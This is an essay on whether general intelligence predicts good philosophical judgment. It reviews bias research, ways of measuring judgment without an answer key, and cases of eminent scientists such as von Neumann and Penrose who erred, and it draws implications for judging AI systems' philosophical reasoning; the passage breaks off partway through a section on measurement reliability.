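# Does Intelligence Bring Good Philosophical Judgment? The Human Evidence and What It Implies for AI

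## The question and how philosophical judgment can be measured

General intelligence is the ability that many different mental tests draw on in common, and psychologists measure it with IQ and similar scores. Philosophical judgment is how well someone reaches and weighs answers to questions that people have no agreed way to settle. Researchers can test whether more intelligent people have better philosophical judgment, but someone first has to decide what counts as judging well, which is a philosophical question. The relationship between the two also matters to writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, who want to know whether a system that surpasses people at science and engineering would be any good at philosophy.

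In 1904, Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. People with large vocabularies, for example, are on average also better than most at copying a pattern with blocks. The psychological term "general intelligence" rests on this finding. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that the psychologist John Carroll re-analyzed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found the same pattern in all of them. A general component accounted for around 40 percent, sometimes more, of the differences between people's scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skill at the particular test and measurement error. So a person with high general intelligence can still be weak in some fields, and philosophy could be one of them.

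Two people who know the same facts about insect nervous systems may still show very different philosophical judgment on whether insect suffering matters morally. One notices that her reason for dismissing insects would also apply to some animals she cares about, so she revises either the reason or the conclusion. The other stops at the first answer that feels comfortable. The difference is in how they treat the considerations, though one would expect the more careful person to reach true answers more often.

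### Why the answer matters for AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, gave the best-known reason to care about this question. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find these questions hard. For example, a civilization that could fill other planets with minds of its own design would have to decide which minds matter and what makes their lives go well, and it would repeat any mistake across all those planets.

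Dai then asks how AI could turn out well in this respect, assuming everything else goes well. People might solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the solutions. They might instead solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they now do mathematical reasoning, and program that in. An AI system might learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or simulate humans doing it. Humanity might stop technological progress before it colonizes space and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or AI systems might remain corrigible, meaning open to their users' correction and control, while enough of those users care about philosophy to get it right eventually. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* concludes that competition, coordination failures and human weaknesses make it hard to reach any of these outcomes without something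 going wrong.

This is a survey of known options, not a proof, and a commenter, Shmi, called it an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that repeatedly failing to find an easy route is still some evidence that none exists. More damagingly, another commenter, William_S, asked how much philosophy a "pretty good" future really requires. Perhaps a decent future doesn't depend on hard questions, even if the best possible one does. Dai conceded a significant chance that people "could just get lucky", but he did not want to rely on it. William_S ended by accepting the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, which he distinguished from the claim that humanity is doomed without great progress in it. That weaker reading seems safer.

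Evidence about people matters here because the premise is that these questions are hard for humans. If greater intelligence reliably made them easier, a sufficiently capable AI system might work through them unaided, and the view known as competence by default would be right. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the post with Dai, thought humans were good at technological progress and bad at philosophical progress. He expected AI to be similar because developers would produce it in roughly the way that evolution and learning produced human minds. He also guessed that the gap might narrow, but said this guess came from "extremely fragile and probably wrong intuitions". Dai worried that the gap could widen instead, because companies have more to gain from technical ability than from philosophical ability, and because scientific work can be checked against experiments, while philosophy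 has no equivalent check.

Human philosophical judgment also matters because people may grade AI systems. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organization Forethought by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog, proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning and that the improved systems then grade their successors. The plan assumes that people can recognize philosophy better than their own more easily than they can produce it. If very able people often misjudge philosophical arguments, the first round of grading will be unreliable.

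### Judging without an answer key

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute. He describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no other established method, and he suspects that no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle all of them. He makes this precise with an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computing machine that can edit its earlier output. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and the final output is correct, but an onlooker never knows whether the current answer is final.

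In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai later compared AI philosophy to image generators that kept drawing hands with four or six fingers. Anyone can spot a bad hand at a glance, so developers get quick feedback, and they can photograph more real hands if they need better data. They have neither advantage with philosophy. Dai afterwards added a note that AI-drawn hands had become much better, which fits his explanation of why that problem was easier. One commenter argued that people would notice a philosophically incompetent system and refuse to give it power, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But people can catch a bad mathematician because mathematics has proofs, and the comparison holds only if they can also recognize bad philosophy, which is the point in dispute.

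Researchers have no answer key for philosophical questions, so they test judgment indirectly. They look at whether a person's verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes, at errors that later thinkers have recognized, and at whether able people agree.

### Two problems that researchers reuse

Much of the work on stability uses case judgments, which are verdicts on imagined cases. Philosophers often call them intuitions, but disagree about what intuitions are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives several rival accounts, which range from defining an intuition as a mental state resembling perception to counting any judgment that applies a philosophical concept to a briefly described situation.

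The most familiar imagined case is the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push version, the bystander is on a footbridge beside a large stranger whose body would stop the trolley, and can save the five only by pushing the stranger to his death. Both actions would save five people and kill one, yet many people who approve of pulling the lever think it is wrong to push. Philosophers still argue about whether any moral difference between the cases justifies the two verdicts.

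An irrelevant factor is one that should not affect a verdict, such as the order in which someone reads the two versions. Reading one may well teach her something about the other, but once she has thought about both, she should reach the same verdicts whichever came first. When the order changes the verdicts, researchers call this an order effect.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the other standard problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programs to combat an "unusual Asian disease" expected to kill 600 people in the United States. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 in each case, and 72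 percent of the 152 respondents preferred program A.

The companion version describes the same outcomes as deaths. Under one program, 400 people will certainly die, while the other offers a one-third probability that nobody dies and a two-thirds probability that all 600 do. Preferences reversed, with most respondents now choosing the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman considered such reversals a significant concern for the theory of rational choice. A framing effect is a change in preference caused by rewording the same facts. The rewording has to preserve the facts exactly, though, and it doesn't for a respondent who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200."

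### What the indirect tests catch and miss

The great advantage of measuring stability is that researchers can infer error without knowing the right answer. Suppose they randomly assign people to two orders of presentation, and 60 percent of one group call an act permissible, against 40 percent of the other. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the order would change the verdicts of at least 20 percent of people. If the order is irrelevant, the correct verdict is the same in both conditions, and each of those people gets it wrong in one of them. Averaged over the two groups, at least 10 percent of the answers are therefore wrong. In general, if the shares are *p* and *q*, the minimum error rate is |*p* − *q*|/2.

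That figure is only a minimum. If both groups had been at 60 percent, it would be zero, and the majority might still be mistaken. Individual verdicts that would have changed in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving the percentages equal. And a person can be stable but wrong, like a dogmatist who answers every case from one false rule and so never shows an order effect. Bentham's Bulldog raises the same possibility about machines, that reflection might make a system's beliefs consistent with each other without correcting its wrong starting points.

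Researchers must also decide which factors are irrelevant, which is itself a philosophical decision. Order and wording are fairly safe choices, but the difference between pushing a man and diverting a trolley is not, because some moral theories give it great weight. Experimental philosophers study philosophical thinking with surveys and experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy*, some have argued that intuitions vary with gender or ethnicity and that incidental emotion can influence them. They take this as a challenge to philosophers' reliance on imagined cases. *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath 2022) describes the most popular reply as the expertise defense, the claim that professional training protects philosophers from such distortions.

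Hindsight can reveal errors in judgments that were stable at the time. Logical positivism, a movement that flourished between the two world wars, held that a statement has factual meaning only if experience could in principle verify it. Serious philosophers believed this, but hardly any do now, partly because the principle does not seem to pass its own test. Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers today plausibly know that logical positivism is false. He says the same of average utilitarianism, roughly the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, though some readers will find that example less secure. A list of past errors is only as reliable as the current opinions of the person who draws it up. It cannot include mistakes that everyone still makes, and it may unfairly include thinkers who reasoned well from the evidence of their time. Famous blunders also don't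 give an error rate, since nobody has counted the equally eminent people who avoided them.

Agreement among able people is some evidence that they have found the truth, and it is better evidence if they reached their views independently. But they may also agree because they share an education, defer to the same admired figures, or belong to a profession that admits only people with certain views. If they give incompatible answers to a question that has a right answer, at least some of them are wrong, but we can't tell from the disagreement which ones. The disagreement also may not come from poor reasoning; Bentham's Bulldog allows that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers. In the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, one commenter suggested building several models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them if they kept agreeing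 as they improved. Dai replied that they could all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had yet thought to test.

Bad judgment is therefore easier to detect than good judgment. An order effect shows that somebody made a mistake, but a person could pass every test and still be wrong about a great deal.

### Guaranteeing, predicting and being needed

People who discuss intelligence and philosophy often confuse claims that need different evidence. The strongest claim is that intelligence guarantees good philosophical judgment, so that nobody above some level of intelligence judges badly. One clear counterexample refutes it, so case histories of brilliant people who judged badly are useful even though they are unrepresentative.

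A more modest claim is that more intelligent people have better judgment on average. A single counterexample can't refute this, just as the early death of one clever person doesn't refute the finding that intelligence predicts a longer life. The strength of prediction varies widely between outcomes. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence test scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16, but only about 0.15 to 0.2 between childhood scores and mortality. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is up to 64 percent for examination results but only about 2 to 4 percent for mortality. To find where philosophical judgment falls in that range, researchers need intelligence scores for many people of differing ability and a defensible measure of how well those people judge.

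Whether intelligence is needed for good judgment is a separate question. Literacy is needed for literary criticism, but many literate people are terrible critics. To test whether intelligence is needed, we would look for people with modest test scores who nonetheless handle philosophical questions well. Studies limited to professors and eminent scientists are unlikely to find them, since few people in those groups score low.

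These distinctions affect what AI developers can infer. If intelligence guaranteed good philosophical judgment in machines as well as people, developers would not need to work on that judgment separately. If intelligence only predicts good judgment, the inference depends on how strong the link is and whether it comes from something else intelligent people tend to have, such as long schooling or the habit of arguing with one another, which a machine may lack. If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, making a system more capable removes one obstacle to good judgment but may leave others.

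## Eminent scientists who went wrong on philosophical questions

People usually cite stories about eminent scientists to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good philosophical judgment, because hardly anyone doubts that these scientists were intelligent. Showing that they were wrong is often harder. Critics can occasionally identify the exact step where the reasoning failed, but more often they can say only that a scientist claimed more than he had shown, or that they reject one of his premises. Some of the most popular stories have little to do with philosophy.

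### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

The best-documented case is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and design early computers. His case concerns quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller things, which in general predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Physicists also describe gases statistically, but only because nobody can track every molecule. Perhaps particles likewise have properties that quantum mechanics leaves out, called hidden variables, which determine each measurement result in advance.

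In a 1932 book on the mathematical foundations of quantum mechanics, von Neumann derived the theory's statistical rules from a few assumptions and showed that these assumptions rule out states in which every quantity has a definite value. He concluded that "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false" if a non-statistical description of elementary processes were possible. For decades physicists cited this as proof that hidden variables were impossible.

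The trouble lies in von Neumann's assumption about averages. In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages for large groups of identically prepared particles, even when no experiment can measure the two quantities together. Von Neumann also required this of hypothetical subgroups in which hidden variables have fixed everything. Every particle in such a subgroup gives the same result when a given quantity is measured, so the average is that result, and the individual values themselves would have to add up.

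Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, applies von Neumann's requirement to spin, a property that makes an electron behave like a tiny magnet. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let *A* be the spin along one axis and *B* the spin along a second axis at right angles to it. *A* + *B* is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between the two axes, so measuring it gives +√2 or −√2. But two hidden values of +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so no hidden variables can meet the requirement.

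The physicist John Bell saw no reason to require that the values of *A* and *B* in each particle add up to the value of *A* + *B*. *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (Bell 1966) explains that a physicist measures *A* with a magnet in one orientation, *B* with the magnet turned, and *A* + *B* with the magnet in a third position. These are different experiments, and nobody gets the third result by adding the other two. Hidden variables have to reproduce the quantum averages, and they can do that even if the values don't add up in each particle.

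Suppose someone prepares many electrons with their spins along the first axis. Measurements of *A* always give +1. Measurements of *B* give +1 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 0. Measurements of *A* + *B* give +√2 about 85 percent of the time and −√2 otherwise, for an average of 1. The averages add, since 1 + 0 = 1, but the values don't add for any single electron.

Bell also built a hidden-variable model that behaves in this way. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (Bertlmann, 2014) gives a version in which each particle carries a hidden arrow pointing in a random direction. To predict a measurement, one adds this arrow to another of equal length that points along the prepared spin, and checks which end of the measuring axis the total leans toward. The hidden arrow fixes the result of every possible spin measurement in advance, and over many particles the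 proportions match quantum mechanics exactly. Bell claimed no physical significance for the model, only that it did what von Neumann's conclusion seemed to rule out.

Bell replaced von Neumann's assumption with a weaker one about quantities that can be measured together, and proved that it still excludes hidden variables in all but the simplest systems. He then pointed out that his own proof also had a questionable premise, that a measurement's result can't depend on which other measurements are made with it.

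### Hermann's objection and the later dispute

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher trained in mathematics, had made the main objection in 1935. She accepted the rule about sums for ordinary quantum states, but argued that nothing guarantees it holds within a subset of the particles picked out by some new feature. Applying the rule there assumes that no such feature influences the results, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, consider her reading of von Neumann more thorough than Bell's.

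Physicists seem to have ignored Hermann. Bertlmann attributes the wide acceptance of von Neumann's proof to his high reputation. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks gives a different explanation, that Hermann's style of argument was unlikely to catch physicists' attention.

Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, also denies that von Neumann made the mistake. He argues that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every kind of hidden variable. In his introduction, von Neumann wrote only that a hidden-variable explanation "will hardly be possible in a satisfactory way", because it conflicts with basic principles of quantum mechanics. One of these principles is that every physical quantity corresponds to an operator, a mathematical object that acts on quantum states. On this reading, which builds on work by the philosopher Jeffrey Bub, the rule about sums can't be false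 because it merely defines what it means to add two quantities that nobody can measure together.

Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's four assumptions already defines such sums, by adding the corresponding operators. The rule about averages is therefore a further claim, and one could drop it for the hidden subgroups without damaging quantum mechanics. They think von Neumann overlooked this option.

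Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, go further than Dieks and say that no such proof exists. They partly blame a translator who rendered the German *prüfen*, "to examine" or "to test", as "to prove". But they acknowledge that Hermann probably read the original German, and the mistranslated word doesn't occur in von Neumann's remark about quantum mechanics being objectively false. That remark supports Mermin and Schack's view, since it is much stronger than his assumptions justify. But if Dieks is right, Hermann, Bell and Mermin all misread a sound argument. Either way, some very able people were wrong about what a short proof established.

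The error was philosophical because von Neumann misjudged what a deeper theory would have to be like, rather than making a mistake in the calculation. The physicist Hans Bethe had wondered whether a brain like his might indicate "a species superior to man". Von Neumann also made a more ordinary mistake in the same book, where he misdescribed an experiment on the scattering of X-rays. *Von Neumann's book, the Compton-Simon experiment and the collapse hypothesis* (2022) suggests that he may have relied on his famous memory instead of looking up the printed papers. Checking them would have corrected the X-ray error, but it couldn't have told him whether hidden values must add up.

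### Eddington and Hawking

Arthur Eddington, the British astrophysicist who led one of the 1919 eclipse expeditions that supported Einstein's theory of gravity, tried to deduce the fine-structure constant without measuring it. This constant expresses the strength of the electromagnetic force as a pure number, close to 1/137. Eddington first argued that its inverse had to be exactly 136, the number of independent entries in a symmetric 16-by-16 table (16 × 17 / 2). He later found a reason to add one, which brought the answer closer to the measurements. The modern value of the inverse is about 137.036, which isn't a whole number.

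Eddington's calculations of the inverse fine-structure constant rested on a philosophical view. He compared physicists to someone who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. He thought some apparent laws of nature really describe our methods of observation, so we could discover them by thinking about how we observe. The idea isn't foolish, but he overreached by expecting exact numbers from it. Later measurements refuted his value of 137, but the argument should have looked weak earlier, because a method that could justify 136 and then 137 doesn't single out either.

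Stephen Hawking claimed that "philosophy is dead" at the start of *The Grand Design*, a popular book he wrote with the physicist Leonard Mlodinow in 2010. They say that philosophers have not kept up with modern science, particularly physics. The philosopher Tim Crane answered in a talk at the British Academy. In *Philosophy, Science and the Value of Understanding*, Crane (2015) observes that the book is itself full of philosophy, above all the view that there is no theory-independent concept of reality, which Hawking and Mlodinow call model-dependent realism. Crane says this claim is trivial if every concept belongs to some theory. He takes them to mean that people can only reach reality through their theories of it.

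Hawking and Mlodinow support this by arguing that the brain builds models of the world from sensory signals. They infer that our mental concepts "are the only reality we can know". Crane replies that this doesn't follow. Philosophers who think we perceive trees and birds directly have never denied that the brain produces perception, so the brain's involvement can't refute them. He adds that the claim about the brain is itself scientific. By their own account, Hawking and Mlodinow can't make it from outside all models.

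Crane was defending his own profession, and he admits that philosophers are bad at explaining themselves to outsiders. A popular book also needn't argue every point in detail. But Crane notes that Hawking and Mlodinow discuss the physics with care while presenting their philosophy as obvious. Scientific American's *Physics Needs Philosophy / Philosophy Needs Physics* makes a related criticism of Hawking and of Steven Weinberg, another eminent physicist who dismissed philosophy. Their remarks address a philosophical question, how science ought to proceed, and their answer comes largely from the logical positivists, as later corrected by Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. The essay argues that they mistook one historical view of science for its permanent logic.

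Hawking's critics point out that he made a bad inference and neglected a body of literature, but they don't refute his broader opinion that physicists now do more than academic philosophers to answer the big questions. Someone could defend that opinion with better arguments.

### Penrose and Gödel

Roger Penrose, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any formal system *F*, meaning a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. If *F* is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, there is a true sentence *G* that it can't prove.

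Suppose that *F* can prove everything a human mathematician could ever establish. Penrose argues that she can still see that *G* is true. She has then established something that *F* can't prove, which contradicts the supposition. Since a computer's proofs always correspond to some formal system, he concludes that she is not a computer.

Critics reject the premise that she can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows her that *G* is true *if F* is consistent, but *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, she must also know that *F* is consistent, which would be hard to know because *F* would be an immensely complicated description of her own mathematical thinking. Able people have trusted inconsistent systems before. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years building one before Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in 1902.

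Penrose replied that he meant what mathematicians can establish in principle, once they have corrected their mistakes, and he offered a revised argument. The philosopher David Chalmers responded that the contradiction in the new version came from assuming that we know our own reasoning to be sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not we are computers. Most specialists side with the critics, but their objection shows only that Penrose hasn't proved his conclusion, which could still be true. Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem in 1951, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve.

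Gödel also left a proof that God exists. It uses "positive" properties, which he leaves largely undefined but governs with axioms. Any positive property could belong to something. A God-like being is one that has every positive property, and being God-like is itself positive, so such a being is possible. Necessary existence is also positive, so a God-like being would exist necessarily. In the logic Gödel used, if something could exist necessarily, then it does exist.

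Computer scientists have since checked this argument with theorem-proving programs and found that Gödel's own notes contained an inconsistency, caused by a clause missing from one definition. When the clause is restored, as in the logician Dana Scott's version, the conclusion follows from the axioms. An atheist must therefore reject at least one axiom, but a believer need not. Some critics reject the axioms because they also imply that everything true is necessarily true, so that nothing could have happened otherwise. That is a serious objection, though some philosophers have accepted this implication on other grounds. Listing the proof as Gödel's mistake about God assumes that there is no God.

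### The Nobel disease and Newton's alchemy

Other lists of clever people's errors draw on Nobel laureates. *The Nobel Disease* (Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2020) examines how far remarkable intelligence protects people from lapses in critical thinking, using examples from the more than 600 laureates in the sciences. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2019) presents the argument more fully, describing seven laureates in detail and listing fourteen more.

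Linus Pauling, who won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, came to believe that large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and treat cancer. He and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron gave the vitamin to 100 patients with advanced cancer and reported that they survived three to four times longer than 1,000 patients who hadn't received it. But the researchers hadn't matched the two groups for age or stage of disease. Three double-blind trials at the Mayo Clinic later found no benefit, and Pauling dismissed them. This was a serious failure of judgment, but it concerned an empirical question that trials could answer.

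Most of the other examples are similar. Pierre Curie took part in séances, Ivar Giaever dismissed global warming, and Arthur Schawlow supported a discredited method of helping disabled people communicate. Lilienfeld and colleagues selected beliefs that were highly implausible given scientific knowledge, rejected by virtually all scientific experts, and based mainly on anecdotes. These criteria favor empirical errors, because philosophers seldom reject a view as unanimously as chemists do.

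A few cases do involve philosophical questions. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the psychiatrist Carl Jung developed the idea of synchronicity, which holds that apparent coincidences reveal a non-causal connection between mind and matter. This claim is at least partly metaphysical. Alexis Carrel promoted eugenics, which combines factual claims about heredity with moral claims about whom society should value, and only the moral claims bear on philosophical judgment.

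Isaac Newton's alchemy is another standard example, and it belongs with the empirical errors. Base metals cannot be turned into gold by chemical means, but nobody in Newton's time had the theory of elements needed to know this. His attempts to extract prophecies from the Bible come closer to philosophy, since they depend on a view about what kind of evidence scripture provides. But many learned people around him shared that view, so it is hard to tell how much of the error was his own.

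### The scientists nobody tells stories about

Suppose that half of ordinary people judge some philosophical question badly, and that great intelligence cuts the error rate to 5 percent. That would be an enormous benefit. Yet in groups of a thousand, the numbers would look like this:

| Group | Judge badly | Judge well |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 eminent scientists | 50 | 950 |
| 1,000 other people | 500 | 500 |

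Suppose that 50 of a thousand eminent scientists went wrong on philosophical questions, and that 500 would have if intelligence gave no protection. Someone collecting stories of such errors would see only the 50, which is more than twice as many as Lilienfeld and colleagues describe and would easily fill a book. A collector who stopped after twenty or thirty stories couldn't tell whether there were 50 such scientists or 500. Even if only one eminent scientist in 200 went wrong, and each did so independently, a group of a thousand would contain at least one case more than 99 percent of the time. So we should expect to find such stories almost regardless of how much intelligence helps.

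Lilienfeld and colleagues treat case histories as existence proofs, which show only that something can happen, and say that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to weird ideas than other scientists. The Swedish philosopher Hansson (2020), writing about the Nobel disease, put the share of laureates affected at 2.7 percent, which he considered not especially high given how widespread such ideas are in society. That figure can't serve as an error rate on philosophical questions, because it leaves out laureates whose odd beliefs nobody recorded, and most of the recorded beliefs aren't philosophical.

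Counterexamples are also easy to find. *Is philosophy dead?* (Times Higher Education, 2015) reports that at the British Academy event where Crane spoke, the historian of science Greg Radick named Charles Darwin, Albert Einstein and Noam Chomsky as powerful scientific thinkers who were also "philosophically literate". His examples are as selective as the stories of scientists who went wrong. To learn whether intelligence predicts philosophical judgment, researchers have to count people in all four combinations of high or low intelligence and good or bad judgment, which means testing people who were not chosen for their mistakes.

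### Overconfidence outside one's own field

The usual explanation for these stories is that success in one field makes people overconfident in other fields. Lilienfeld and colleagues suggest that very intelligent people may come to feel omniscient or invulnerable, and may notice other people's biases while missing their own. They also think that critical thinking depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. They compare it to athletic skill, noting that Michael Jordan, perhaps the greatest basketball player ever, was a mediocre hitter in minor league baseball.

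Hansson reports a further reason, offered by the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees said that older scientists seldom match their earlier work, so they can become administrators, do mediocre research in their old field, or move into new fields they haven't mastered. He thought the last choice was all too common. Crane says much the same about scientists who take up philosophy in middle age without reading what philosophers have written. His example is Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. In 1994 Crick presented the idea that mental life is identical with brain processes as an "astonishing hypothesis". Thomas Hobbes had held a similar view in the seventeenth century, and the idea had been mainstream among English-speaking philosophers since the 1950s.

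This explanation suits Pauling and Hawking better than von Neumann, who went wrong on the foundations of a theory he understood as well as anyone alive. Penrose studied the relevant logic closely and answered his critics at length, and Eddington's error came from a philosophical idea about his own subject. Ignorance of a field therefore can't fully explain these errors. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether eminent scientists are more overconfident outside their fields than other people are. Their overconfidence may just attract more attention, since unknown amateurs rarely find a publisher for their theories.

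### Mathematical ability in AI systems

These cases give AI developers a reason not to treat excellence in mathematics or physics as a guarantee of good philosophical judgment. A program that checked von Neumann's derivation line by line would not have caught the error Hermann found, because such a program tests whether conclusions follow from assumptions, and she objected to an assumption. An AI system could likewise become excellent at deriving consequences while remaining poor at judging which premises to believe.

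The reception of von Neumann's proof also suggests a risk for people who use AI systems. Hermann published her objection within three years, but most physicists went on trusting the proof for another three decades, apparently in part because von Neumann had written it. People could defer in the same way to an AI system with a spectacular record in mathematics, even on questions where that record is weak evidence. They would need to examine the premises of its philosophical arguments separately.

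These cases don't show that a mathematically stronger system will be worse at philosophy, or even that it won't be better. To find out, developers would have to measure philosophical judgment directly in systems of differing mathematical ability, including the systems that do well.

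## What intelligence tests and training studies predict about judgment

Psychologists have given intelligence and reasoning tests to many people who weren't chosen for their mistakes, and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation is 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 if it predicts the other perfectly. Nobody has measured how intelligence correlates with philosophical judgment. The closest evidence comes from research on biases, which are systematic reasoning errors such as the framing effect, and from comparisons between people who have and haven't studied philosophy.

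### Biases that more intelligent people share

Psychologists Keith Stanovich (University of Toronto) and Richard West (James Madison University) have long argued that intelligence tests leave out much of what makes someone a good thinker. They distinguish intelligence from rationality, which they define as having appropriate goals, acting sensibly on them, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) reported seven studies in which many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability.

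They included framing effects; anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate toward it; and the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a bad plan because they have already spent money on it. The conjunction effect is best known from a problem about a woman named Linda, whose description suggests a feminist activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

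A few items on the list are errors only if a disputed philosophical view is correct. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, and many moral philosophers think this judgment is correct. Certainty effects are preferences for a sure thing that conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which some philosophers reject. Framing and anchoring are safer examples of error, since hardly anyone defends letting an irrelevant number change an estimate.

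In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found some biases that more able people do tend to avoid. One is denominator neglect, such as preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 8 is more than 1. Another is probability matching. If a light turns red 70 percent of the time and green otherwise, always guessing red is right 70 percent of the time. People often guess red only 70 percent of the time, which makes them right 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Ability also helps with belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, and with a card problem devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In one version, a person sees four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, and is given the rule that any card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They have to choose the two cards that could show that the rule is false. The correct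 choices are A and 7. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

Intelligence seems to help more when a task alerts people that their first answer needs checking. When Tversky and Kahneman tested framing with the disease problem, each person saw only one version, so they had no cue that the wording might be affecting their choice. Someone who reads both versions can notice that they describe the same outcomes and make the two answers agree. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West describe the framing, anchoring and conjunction effects as quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version.

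They explain this by separating two steps. A person first has to notice that her initial response might be wrong, and then hold it back while she works out a better one. Intelligence helps a great deal with the second step, because reasoning from premises one doesn't believe takes mental effort. It helps much less with noticing. Philosophical questions seldom come with a warning about which assumption needs checking, so the experiments without a warning are probably better evidence about philosophical judgment.

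### Arguing for one's own side

Myside bias, the tendency to produce and evaluate arguments in ways that favor one's existing beliefs, is the bias closest to ordinary philosophical work. In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins found that more intelligent people could think of more arguments on an issue, but intelligence had much less to do with how many arguments they found against their own position. An intelligent philosopher may therefore write a longer defense of her view without looking much harder for its faults.

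Stanovich and West later studied myside bias with the psychologist Maggie Toplak. Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against controversial proposals, such as making students pay the full cost of university. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of the imbalance did not correlate with their cognitive ability. Stanovich and West had students grade other people's reasoning about abortion, and the more able students favored their own side as much as the others did. Stanovich and West also examined 15 beliefs that people tended to hold when it suited them. For example, smokers were less likely to accept that secondhand smoke harms health. The more able students showed no less bias on any of the 15.

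In one of the 2008 experiments, Stanovich and West told one group of American students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told another group the same about the Ford Explorer, an American vehicle, and asked whether Germany should ban it. The figure was real for the Explorer. In the first group, 78.4 percent supported a ban, compared with 51.4 percent in the second. The difference was as large among students above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

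Some of this difference may not be bias. An American may hesitate to tell Germany what to do about its roads, whoever made the car. People can also hold beliefs that suit them because they have seen different evidence. A religious person, for example, may know more honest religious people than an atheist does. And someone with good reasons for a belief should look harder at an experiment that contradicts it. These explanations don't fit the argument-writing task as well, since the instructions asked for arguments on both sides.

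When each person sees only one version, researchers can't score any individual's bias, so they have to compare the size of the effect between higher-ability and lower-ability people. If the two groups are equal in size, the estimated difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect. A study that easily detects a framing effect could therefore miss a moderate benefit of intelligence.

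Other experiments found that ability does help with belief bias. A typical problem states that everything people smoke is good for their health and that people smoke cigarettes, then asks whether it follows that cigarettes are good for their health, which it does. These experiments explicitly told participants to assume the premises were true, however false they seemed, whereas nobody told the students in the abortion task to set their own opinions aside.

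### Noise and narrow samples

Low correlations can come from poor measurement as well as from a weak link. A score on any short test partly reflects luck, such as a misread question or a lucky guess. Psychologists call a test reliable if luck plays little part in the differences between people's scores, and express this as a number from 0 to 1. Luck in one test is unrelated to luck in another, so it dilutes the correlation between them:

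observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

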